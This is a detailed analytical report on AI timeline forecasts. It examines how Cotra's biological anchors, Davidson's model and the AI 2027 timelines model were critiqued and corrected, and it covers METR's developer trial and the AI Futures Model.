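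Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the goal as twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, developers close log₁₀(3.6) = 0.556 orders a year, so they need 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years and reach the goal in about 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, they close 1.029 orders a year, need 11.7 years and reach it in about 2032.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 is hard to reproduce. Cotra's long-run trends had spending doubling every two years, and computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each doubling every 2.5 years. Together these give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which is also Crox's figure for Davidson's original settings. At that pace, twelve orders of magnitude take just over 30 years, which gives a date around 2050, matching Cotra's estimate. Alexander's number may be an average that includes faster early growth, or it may be a mistake, since 3.6 is also his figure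 for the growth of physical computation alone in Epoch's data. Either way, his comparison probably understates how far the models were from the measured trend.

Crox then put new inputs into Davidson's model. He made two changes, and their separate effects are instructive:

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth figures only | late 2034 |
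| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but faster growth alone brings the date only to late 2034. Crox attributes about half of the change to the growth figures.

The other half depends on a much less certain estimate. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put those systems at about 10^27 effective operations and used Davidson's curve relating computation to automation to estimate that 100% would take 2 × 10^32, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10^36. He cited METR's tests of research engineering, in which the best models matched people who had worked for about four hours, and interviews in which researchers expected software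 engineering to be automated first. Neither source includes a percentage, and Crox admitted that his was hard to ground empirically. With 1% instead of 2.5%, and a longer gap to full automation, his requirement rises to 10^35.

In this report's taxonomy, the growth figures are new evidence, and the lower requirement is mostly a change of judgement, though observations prompted it.

### How the algorithmic estimate went wrong

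Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on her other three main inputs. Her main source was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured on six image classifiers. She knew of one other systematic study, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), but didn't examine it closely, because Grace had written it largely before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into halving times. Paul Christiano, who knew the study, told her it was consistent with halvings every 13 to 36 months.

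Cotra's own, longer halving times were two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, three for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and three and a half for the human lifetime anchor. The figure of 2.5 years, or a 1.3-fold improvement a year, is a fair summary.

Epoch's threefold yearly gain is one halving every seven and a half months, faster than anything Cotra had in front of her. A simple calculation separates the effect of her judgement from the effect of the evidence she had. It uses her long-run trends and the same twelve orders, and changes one thing at a time:

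| Assumption about algorithms | Halving time | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's summary figure | 30 months | 2.5-fold | 31 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 16 months | 3.1-fold | 24 |
| Epoch's measurement | 7.6 months | 5.6-fold | 16 |
| Epoch's measurement, with its physical computation too | 7.6 months | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for about seven years, and the limits of the published evidence account for about eight. If she had used the 16-month figure without adjusting it, her forecast would still have been too late. Alexander made the same point to a reader who suspected that she had chosen the number to get the answer she wanted.

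Alexander attributes the gap to task difficulty, which he says strongly affects measured progress. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy gains on AlexNet's task, whereas the hardest tasks of the day still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had argued, reasonably but wrongly, that a narrow test would overstate the rate of progress.

Cotra's model also limited how much algorithms could improve in total. For the medium-horizon anchor, where the middle of her distribution lay, they could reduce the 2020 requirement by at most three orders of magnitude. In the simplified calculation of her dates, the cost of a training run had to fall 1.3-million-fold, or 6.1 orders of magnitude, before anybody could afford it. At the pace Cotra assumed, algorithms supplied three of those orders by 2045 and hardware supplied the rest. Faster algorithms would have reached the limit sooner, but hardware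 would still have needed until about 2045 to supply its part. Correcting the pace of algorithmic progress without raising the limit would therefore have barely moved that anchor's date.

This qualifies Alexander's claim that correcting one parameter would have brought the forecast very close. The claim holds if the corrected trend could continue past Cotra's limit. Threefold annual progress from 2020 to 2025 adds up to 2.4 orders of magnitude, so the data Crox used showed that Cotra's pace was wrong, but progress had not yet reached her limit.

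Epoch's figure is uncertain too, because it rests on a few data points that combine different tests, and part of the apparent gain may come from better training data. Crox mentions critics who think Epoch confuses efficiency gains with the advantages of larger models, and his most conservative scenario cuts the rate to 1.5-fold a year. Davidson's report described software as doubling roughly once a year, well above the 30% a year that Crox attributes to his model's settings.

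Cotra's physical inputs were much more accurate. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations, or 4 × 10^26 in all. Alexander told a reader that her figure for the largest model of 2025 was almost exactly right, which impressed him because she had to foresee in 2020 that companies would soon spend heavily on computation. One reader who had doubted this part of her report in 2020 later conceded that investors had provided the money, including lenders he had expected to be cautious. She and Davidson did not account for companies also training their largest models for longer.

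In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, mainly because she lowered the bar for a transformative model. She did not correct the estimate of algorithmic progress. The revision covered roughly ten of the about 18 years between her original median and the date that Epoch's figures imply, but it would be generous to say she had partly discovered the mistake.

### The critics of 2021 and 2022

Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could forecast what researchers would know, and that a change of methods would make the calculation irrelevant. In 2026, Alexander concluded that no such change had happened. He counted two times in the history of AI when a trend sped up. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. Time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers taught models to spend more computation on thinking before they answer, but he thought this change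 was too small to undermine a model that works in orders of magnitude.

Yet Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come earlier than Cotra's median with or without a new method, because if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, people would probably find another one first. Alexander thinks this was basically right, and that deep learning itself turned out to be the quick route. The record also fits Yudkowsky's complaint about knowledge better than Alexander allows, because the input that failed was the one that measured what researchers would discover. But Epoch has since charted that input as a fairly steady trend, which Yudkowsky had suggested could not be done.

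The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had described Cotra's model as a roundabout way of assuming that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. This assumption mattered less than he thought, because transformative AI now looks reachable before the trend breaks. He also noted that her forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers. He criticized her for spending her time on the wrong things, not for admitting how little she had spent on this forecast. The forecast turned out to be the model's main weakness, though he had treated it as secondary to the Moore's law assumption.

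Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did best. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also pointed out that she had entered her halving times as single numbers, so the decades-long spread in her forecast reflected her uncertainty about the training requirement but not about the pace of improvement.

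If the compute requirement is known to be exactly twelve orders of magnitude, and the modeller gives a one-in-four chance that algorithms improve threefold a year, the simple calculation gives a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra's published figure, which included her uncertainty about the requirement, was 15%. A range for the pace of algorithmic progress might have shown her which input needed more work, but only if it had been wide enough to include threefold yearly improvement. That pace halves the compute needed about every seven and a half months, and the studies she had did not report halving times that short.

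Other critics had objected to the anchors themselves, but their objections have turned out to matter little. Alexander reports that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He also uses METR's measurements to rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, since AI can already do tasks of that length without being transformative. This test doesn't work as he presents it, because METR's horizon and Cotra's are different quantities. A model trained on very short examples can still go on to complete long tasks, and Cotra's GPT-N anchor was about that possibility.

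### Did the answer come first?

One reader of Alexander's review suggested instead that social pressure had perhaps more or less fixed Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had entered a better figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. He described this as ordinary motivated thinking, not deceit. As evidence, he noted that her revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed it mostly to thinking and conversation rather than events. He acknowledged that the revision came before ChatGPT, and so before the largest shift in opinion.

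Alexander answered that he had become less inclined to believe this as he looked into it. He said Cotra had little freedom in choosing her estimate of algorithmic progress, the number that turned out wrong, because there was only one usable study. Most of her other numbers, he said, were about right. The reader replied that several changes in her 2022 post shortened the forecast without altering that estimate, so she could have reached an earlier date the same way in 2020.

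The biological anchors model does leave its users free to choose the inputs. Kokotajlo changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he believed and got a median of about 2030. But that freedom isn't evidence that social pressure moved Cotra's forecast. Her forecast moved earlier between 2020 and 2022, which would have happened whether she was following the arguments or her friends. Her own admission of pressures on both sides is better evidence, but it doesn't show a net direction.

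Kokotajlo's experiment was also central to a dispute about Open Philanthropy on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote there that if the organisation sponsored and cited Cotra's report, this reflected badly on the organisation, more than on her. He thought his 2021 critique was clearly correct in retrospect but had had roughly no effect on the people who commissioned the work. Kokotajlo replied that his own forecasts of early AI had built on Cotra's framework. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050 equally well, people who used it did not admit that their intuition came first. Kokotajlo said that in his case, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he would emphasise this more in future releases.

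Another participant found Yudkowsky's judgement too harsh. This participant said that Cotra had claimed little confidence in the report, had mentioned advisers who expected AI sooner, and had changed her forecast substantially within two years. The participant added that the report had helped persuade people with even later forecasts to bring them forward. Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy had promoted the estimate and been guided by it. He said he would not have objected if Open Philanthropy had published the report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

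Yudkowsky's case is weakest on how much the estimate guided anyone. According to Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, even a ten-year change in the median made little difference to its grants. His stronger point is that a single headline date can shape opinion well beyond the grants, even when it comes with caveats.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra has since joined METR and begun to publish forecasts that can be checked within months. On 14 January 2026, she scored her predictions for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence and made new ones. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. A friend told her that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. With the same predicted growth, that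 would have risen to about $24 billion.

Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. When she made the forecast, the best model had a horizon of just under five hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would automate nearly all AI research during the year, which she defined as a leading company slowing by less than 25% if it dismissed all its technical staff. She gave a 5% chance that AI would be better than the top human expert in every field.

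Cotra revised the first of these forecasts after about seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so her median required only one more doubling in ten months. In March, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, well beyond the range she had thought likely in January. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks that long and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the model's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

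Cotra explained that she had relied on the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours, and had set her forecast only slightly higher in case the faster pace of recent years continued. She also said horizons might now lengthen even faster, because people can divide a project of several months into parts for different workers, unlike an hour of debugging. If AI can do the parts and keep good records, it may not need a horizon as long as the whole project.

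Cotra's March 2026 revision differed from her 2022 one. In 2022 she described gradual changes in her thinking, ranked arguments above observations, and gave the surprising benchmark results little weight. In March 2026, after a single new measurement contradicted her forecast, she said plainly that it had been too low. The 24-hour forecast was also easier to check, since anyone could compare it with METR's next result, while a median of 2050 could not have been shown wrong within two months.

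Cotra's estimate of the chance that AI research would be automated that year hardly changed. After she put it at 10% in January, other forecasters, including some who generally expected advanced AI sooner than she did, told her that seemed high. By March she again thought 10% was about right. She could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out automation that year, but she thought it much more likely to happen within the next three to five years.

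In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her scores for ten more predictions from January. She had thought five were about 80% likely to come true by December and five about 20% likely. Two AI models helped her judge the results, and they sometimes disagreed. AI had completed a Pokémon game in about 50 hours and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had rated likely. It had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people doubted that it could write up its results well enough for a leading journal, so she counted the journal prediction, which she had rated unlikely, as met only "in spirit". No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, another prediction she had rated unlikely.

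Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not think this meant she should raise her odds of the extreme outcomes by a similar amount. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and in January people whose views she respected had told her that these predictions were probably a little too optimistic.

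## April to July 2025: the AI 2027 timelines model and its corrections

The AI Futures Project built a model on METR's time horizons a year before Cotra made her 2026 forecasts about them. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, with two alternative endings. In the scenario, the leading AI company develops a superhuman coder in 2027, after which progress becomes much faster. Five research supplements give the authors' reasons for thinking the scenario plausible.

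Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic (then at Harvard University and a part-time intern at METR) and the forecasting company FutureSearch produced the supplement about dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have a Superhuman Coder, or SC. A company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to carry out experiments but don't have to choose them. The milestone is much narrower than Cotra's transformative AI, since a company could reach it privately before the wider economy changed. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic, government slowdown or serious supply disruption interferes.

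### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, starts from the best public AI model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The modeller then chooses how long the horizon must become and how fast it will grow.

The two authors disagreed widely about how long a horizon an AI would need. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough, but Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland believed that an AI able to do six-month projects from a real company would probably be enough. But METR's tasks lack some of the difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and the people METR timed were neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code. He therefore expected an AI to need a much longer horizon on METR's scale. Both authors counted working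 time, at 2,000 hours a year. Jurkovic's threshold is therefore about 960 times the starting horizon, or 9.9 doublings, and Lifland's is 80,000 times, or 16.3 doublings.

METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and every three and a half months from 2024 onward, though the second figure came from only a few models. The AI 2027 timelines model used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9. Lifland gave a 45% probability that this pace would hold, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and 10% that each doubling would take 10% longer. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%.

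Under the superexponential assumption, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1 months. The choice of curve matters more than the disagreement about the threshold:

| Growth of the time horizon | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 71 | 168 |

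The top row cannot exceed 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), however high the threshold, because the horizon becomes infinite at that point. The model then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to count as an SC, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems internally than they have released.

### The speed-up from AI research

The table's figures are in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the real pace to rise as AI took over more of the research. They expressed this as a progress multiplier, the number of times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. They put the multiplier at about 1.1 in early 2025. Their median estimates for the multiplier when an SC arrives were 8.5 for Lifland and 5.5 for Jurkovic, both with wide ranges.

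The authors estimated that better algorithms and more computation each supplied half of AI progress in 2024. AI research speeds up only the algorithmic half, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75, times as fast as in 2024. The authors' code raised the multiplier smoothly between the start and the SC, so every curve bends upward when plotted against calendar time, including the one they called exponential.

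### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland placed more weight on the other model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. On the five tasks the authors used, the median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6. They judged that the best human would average about 1.5 and called this score saturation. Fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores gave a date in 2026 for reaching it. Lifland and Jurkovic then chose their own ranges for that date, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

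An AI that saturates RE-Bench still lacks abilities that a programmer at an AI company needs. The authors put these in an order, each harder than the last, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each would take:

| Ability still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
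| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months, and the FutureSearch forecasters' medians add up to about 75. Most of the entries are guesses, as the authors acknowledged for several of them. For the gap about tests and instructions, for example, Lifland guessed how much AI systems would lose without feedback on RE-Bench, how far that would go towards making the tasks realistically vague, and how much of the gap earlier progress would already have closed. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges and kept its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

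The simulations and the forecasters' adjustments to them produced these medians for the SC, with 80% intervals:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

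### What the authors believed when they published

None of the forecasters in the table had an overall median of 2027. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, one year after his median for the SC. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project and had previously worked at OpenAI, had a median of 2028. The year 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year.

The scenario's 2027 date predates the timelines model. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about gaps had convinced him, although he suspected that slower gains from ordinary training had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved in the opposite direction, from a median of 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 by December, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. The scenario was nearly finished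 when Kokotajlo changed his mind, and one of the scenario's authors recalled in a comment under the essay *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that it was too late to move everything back a year.

The group disclosed the difference, but not prominently. The first footnote on the front page explained that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer" than the scenario and that the story showed "something like our mode". The summary table of the timelines supplement gave Lifland's and Jurkovic's numbers. Kokotajlo's 2028 was in neither place, as far as the same commenter could remember, although he had posted it publicly two months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the essay, had read closely but still thought that Kokotajlo had moved to 2028 because of events after publication. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently,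 and in November 2025 it added a paragraph on the mode and the medians to the scenario's website.

### Lifland's update of May 2025

The authors had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and Peter Johnson was among the first to do so. Lifland made a set of changes that Johnson had suggested or inspired, and dated the new version 7 May. He published the effect of each change in months, which makes it possible to sort them by the kinds of revision that this report distinguishes:

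| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as software improves | +13 | +8 | Remodelling, partly correction |
| Superexponential growth becomes likelier at longer horizons | +5 | −1 | Remodelling |
| A range for software's share of progress | +3 | +2 | Remodelling |
| A range for how much each doubling speeds up | +1 | +1 | Remodelling |
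| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 | Change of judgement |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 | Change of judgement |
| New forecast of computation | 0 | +2 | Change of judgement |

Lifland ran only 5,000 simulations for each effect, and the individual effects don't add up exactly to the total. With all the changes, his median for the SC moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other model. The most likely year moved less, from 2026 to 2027 in the time-horizon model and from 2027 to a tie between 2027 and 2028 in the other.

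The largest change adopted an assumption from Davidson's model. In April, the code set the research multiplier directly, based on the remaining distance to an SC. In May, Lifland combined human and AI labour with computation into a total research effort, and required this total to double for each equal step of progress. A sudden increase in AI labour then helps less, because each step needs more work than the last. He called this a modelling improvement, whereas the group described it as a fix in its December account.

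None of the seven changes was a new measurement of AI systems. Almost all of the 15 to 18 months added to the forecast came from rethinking the structure of the calculation. Lifland did not announce the new version when he made it, and it appeared on the website only in June. He apologised for this after a second critic had spent weeks on the old version.

### The critique of the superexponential curve

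The second critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, published a long critique of the model and its code in June 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered in a comment within days, awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and at first wrote that the criticisms would not move their median much. Lifland later edited that sentence to say that they might. The AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

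titotal's main target was the 40% to 45% probability for a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. The April supplement had four arguments for it. Horizons had recently been doubling faster, and people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one day to two. The remaining two were in footnotes. One claimed that companies now release models sooner after training them, and the other that a superhuman AI ought to have an infinite horizon, which the authors themselves were not sure about.

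titotal objected to all of these. The recent speed-up could be a temporary bump, or a new steady pace. A month-long project might be harder for an AI than the authors supposed, since there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. And the argument about release dates pointed the wrong way. If older models had waited longer before release, companies had really finished them earlier than METR's graph showed, so progress since then had been slower than it looked. The authors accepted this last point and marked the footnote as mistaken. They also agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and that their thinking in April had been underdeveloped.

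They did not lower the probability, however, and by December they thought it should have been higher than 45%. First, METR measures tasks in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. Lifland allowed that such an AI might still fail more than 20% of the time at extremely long tasks, which would make its horizon finite, but he thought this less likely. Second, long projects depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one project to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge, which carries over less.

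These reasons support some acceleration eventually, but they give little indication of when it begins or how strong it is. Lifland checked the 10% figure against his intuition by estimating the difficulty of various steps before looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and comparing weeks with years suggested 30% less. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but did not regard his estimates as strong evidence. The authors kept their conclusion but largely replaced their reasons for it. In April they had doubted the argument from infinite horizons, and in December they put it first. The 45% therefore looks like a judgement they already held and later found better arguments for.

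The critique also showed that METR's measurements were consistent with very different forecasts. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, and the other reached a horizon of a few months. The AI 2027 authors said they liked this part of the critique and agreed with it, but they saw it as a reason for people to publish more scenarios, not for them to withdraw theirs.

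### How little the starting horizon mattered

In the superexponential case, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. titotal pointed out that the date would be the same if the AI of 2025 could only do tasks lasting a few nanoseconds. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely year for the SC was still 2026.

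The authors disputed that this was a defect. They argued that lowering the starting horizon requires lengthening the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Their example was a horizon of one millisecond, which must double 19.8 times to reach 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the doubling time is 4.5 months once the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the first doubling must take 4.5 ÷ 0.9^19.8, or about 36 months. The horizon would then become infinite after 30 years, not 45 months.

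This answers the nanosecond example well, though nothing in the April code linked the two inputs. In May, Lifland had instead advised that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is superexponential at that point. Another problem is that, in the superexponential case, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the current doubling time and the rate of acceleration. METR's data constrain the doubling time only loosely, and the authors had picked the rate of acceleration without spending much time on alternatives. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. At 5% it takes 90 months, and at 20% it takes under two years. The April model fixed the rate at 10%. Lifland gave it a range in May, which moved the medians by only a month, but a range around 10% doesn't test whether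 10% was the right centre.

### The research speed-up, run backwards

titotal's most damaging test was to run the research multiplier into the past. The authors had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022 to 2024 than it would have been without them. Their formula gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI had been holding researchers back.

The cause was a programming mistake. Lifland meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, because he thought going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% one was about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead. Halfway to an SC, it gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, where he intended 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. As a result, AI sped up its own development far too early in the simulation.

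The effect can be checked by hand. The authors estimate the typical distance to an SC in this model as roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The overall pace at any point is the average of the multiplier *m* and 1, so crossing the distance takes 60 × ∫ 2 ÷ (1 + *m*) d*x* months, with *x* running from 0 at the start to 1 at the SC. This gives 31 months with the published formula for *m* and 39 with the intended one. The 8-month difference is close to the 9 months that the authors found when they corrected the code and reran the simulation.

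They accepted this criticism fully. They checked the repaired formula against six people's estimates, including their own, of how much past models had sped up research, and it now agreed within the range of uncertainty. The superexponential curve also matched METR's older measurements better than before, while the exponential one matched the earliest three worse. They admitted that the better fit was largely luck. They had not run the model backwards before publishing, and wrote that doing so would have revealed the bug.

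### Graphs, wording and the fitted curve

titotal also found that a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed METR's data with a curve rising through them towards 2027, did not come from the model. Its caption described doublings that each get 15% easier, while the supplement used 10%. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, had compared newly released AI models with this curve and presented the match as some evidence for the forecast.

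The authors apologised and agreed that they should have plotted a real run of the model or labelled the curve as an illustration. Well after the critique, they found that the curve wasn't the illustration they had intended either, because the code applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. Correcting this did not change the forecast dates, since the graph was never part of the simulation. They still thought titotal exaggerated the graph's importance. The false curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model, so they argued that new AI models would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if they had plotted a real run. That is true, but a measurement well above a model's curve is also evidence that the curve is wrong. The comparisons could not show whether the model was predicting well, though readers would have thought they did.

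A similar complaint concerned RE-Bench. The supplement displayed a fitted S-curve, but the code did not use it and instead drew the saturation date from ranges that each forecaster had chosen. The curve was also a weak guide because the authors had assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0. With an assumed limit below 1.5, it would never have reached saturation. The authors replied that their forecasts had always been adjustments to the fitted date, and that their table gave the ranges and a reason for departing from the fit. titotal retracted an initial claim that the range was missing from the supplement. The authors clarified the wording and accepted that they had joined the RE-Bench part of the model to the time-horizon part badly. They gave no figure for how much a better join would have changed the median.

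Smaller edits followed in December. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that "exponential" described the curve before any speed-up from AI research, and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland also reported a mistake in his estimate of the cost and speed gap, which had a median of 6.9 months. He wrote that the same reasoning, done correctly, would have given 0.7 years from RE-Bench data or 1.9 years from Epoch AI's price data. He did not say how much this would have changed his SC forecast.

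### What the corrections added up to

The changes prompted by titotal and Johnson, plus a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Of the 27 months, 18 came with the May version, mostly from remodelling. The other nine match the effect of the interpolation bug. Fixing that bug was the clearest correction of the episode, because it required no new information about AI and anyone could have found the bug on the day the code came out.

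The authors admitted to errors rather than just calling the changes an update. They wrote that the model had contained "a few outright errors" alongside important limitations, and that "this sort of thing is normal" in a young field. Among other comparisons, they said that fixing an error in key parameters of Davidson's model moved its date from about 2040 to about 2030. Calling that an error stretches the word, because the 2030 date came from later measurements and from Crox's own judgement. A parameter that turns out wrong when new data arrive is a different kind of failure from a formula that doesn't do what its author meant.

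### METR's developer trial

By July 2025, Lifland had moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. In the group's later history of its forecasts, he explained the change only as "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". Uplift is the usual term for how much AI speeds people up, so "downlift" almost certainly refers to a trial that METR published that month.

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most who used them worked with the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. Beforehand they had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

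The trial covered a few people working on code they knew very well with early-2025 tools, so it didn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. METR began a second trial later that year and reported in February 2026 that its estimates now pointed to a speed-up, but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR considered them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and either didn't take part or didn't submit those tasks.

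In July 2025, though, METR's first result was new evidence about an input to the model. The authors had assumed that AI already made algorithmic progress about 10% faster, partly because of how useful it seemed to researchers. METR showed that people using AI tools could badly misjudge how much the tools sped them up. In the 60-month calculation with the repaired formula, cutting the current speed-up from 10% to 1% moves the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC) from 39 months to 46. A result like METR's could therefore justify delaying the model's forecast by several months, if Lifland assumed that it applied to AI companies as well as open-source projects.

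Lifland did not say how much of his two-year shift came from the trial and how much from the corrections. The corrections look large enough to account for all of it, since they moved the two versions of the model by 15 and 27 months. But in April he had already placed his own median for the SC two to three years after the model's, partly because he thought the model might be confused or missing something. Having allowed for errors in advance, he should have moved by less than the full correction when they were found. If he did, part of the two years must have come from the trial or a further change of judgement.

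## August 2025 to January 2026: a new model, later dates and the press

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates than even the corrected version of the old one. Within about a week, newspapers were reporting that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for the destruction of humanity. Much of that coverage compared dates that measured different things, and the authors' own presentation had made that mistake easy to make.

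### How the new model reaches a date

The main milestone became the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers. A company that dismissed them and gave the AC 5% of its computing power would work as fast as it would have with those programmers and no AI. The April model's Superhuman Coder (SC) also had to outnumber and outpace the programmers.

One part of the model estimates how much effective compute an AC would require. Cotra had based her requirement on the brain, but the AI Futures Project thought that by 2025 the performance of real systems was better evidence. Its modellers relate METR's time horizon to effective compute, choose the horizon at which an AI could replace a coding staff, and extend the curve to that horizon to find the effective compute required.

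The other part estimates when the leading company will have that much. The company's researchers need programming and computation for experiments to improve its software, and AI does a growing share of the programming. AI therefore speeds up research well before it can do all the programming, and the dates depend heavily on how large that early speed-up is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the required horizon is 20 doublings away and each doubling takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. Reaching the horizon then takes 6.7 orders of magnitude, or 6.7 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If a shortage of chips or money cuts growth to fivefold, it takes 9.5 years. If growth stays tenfold but each doubling needs 5% less effective compute than the one before, it takes 4.3 orders of magnitude, or 4.3 years.

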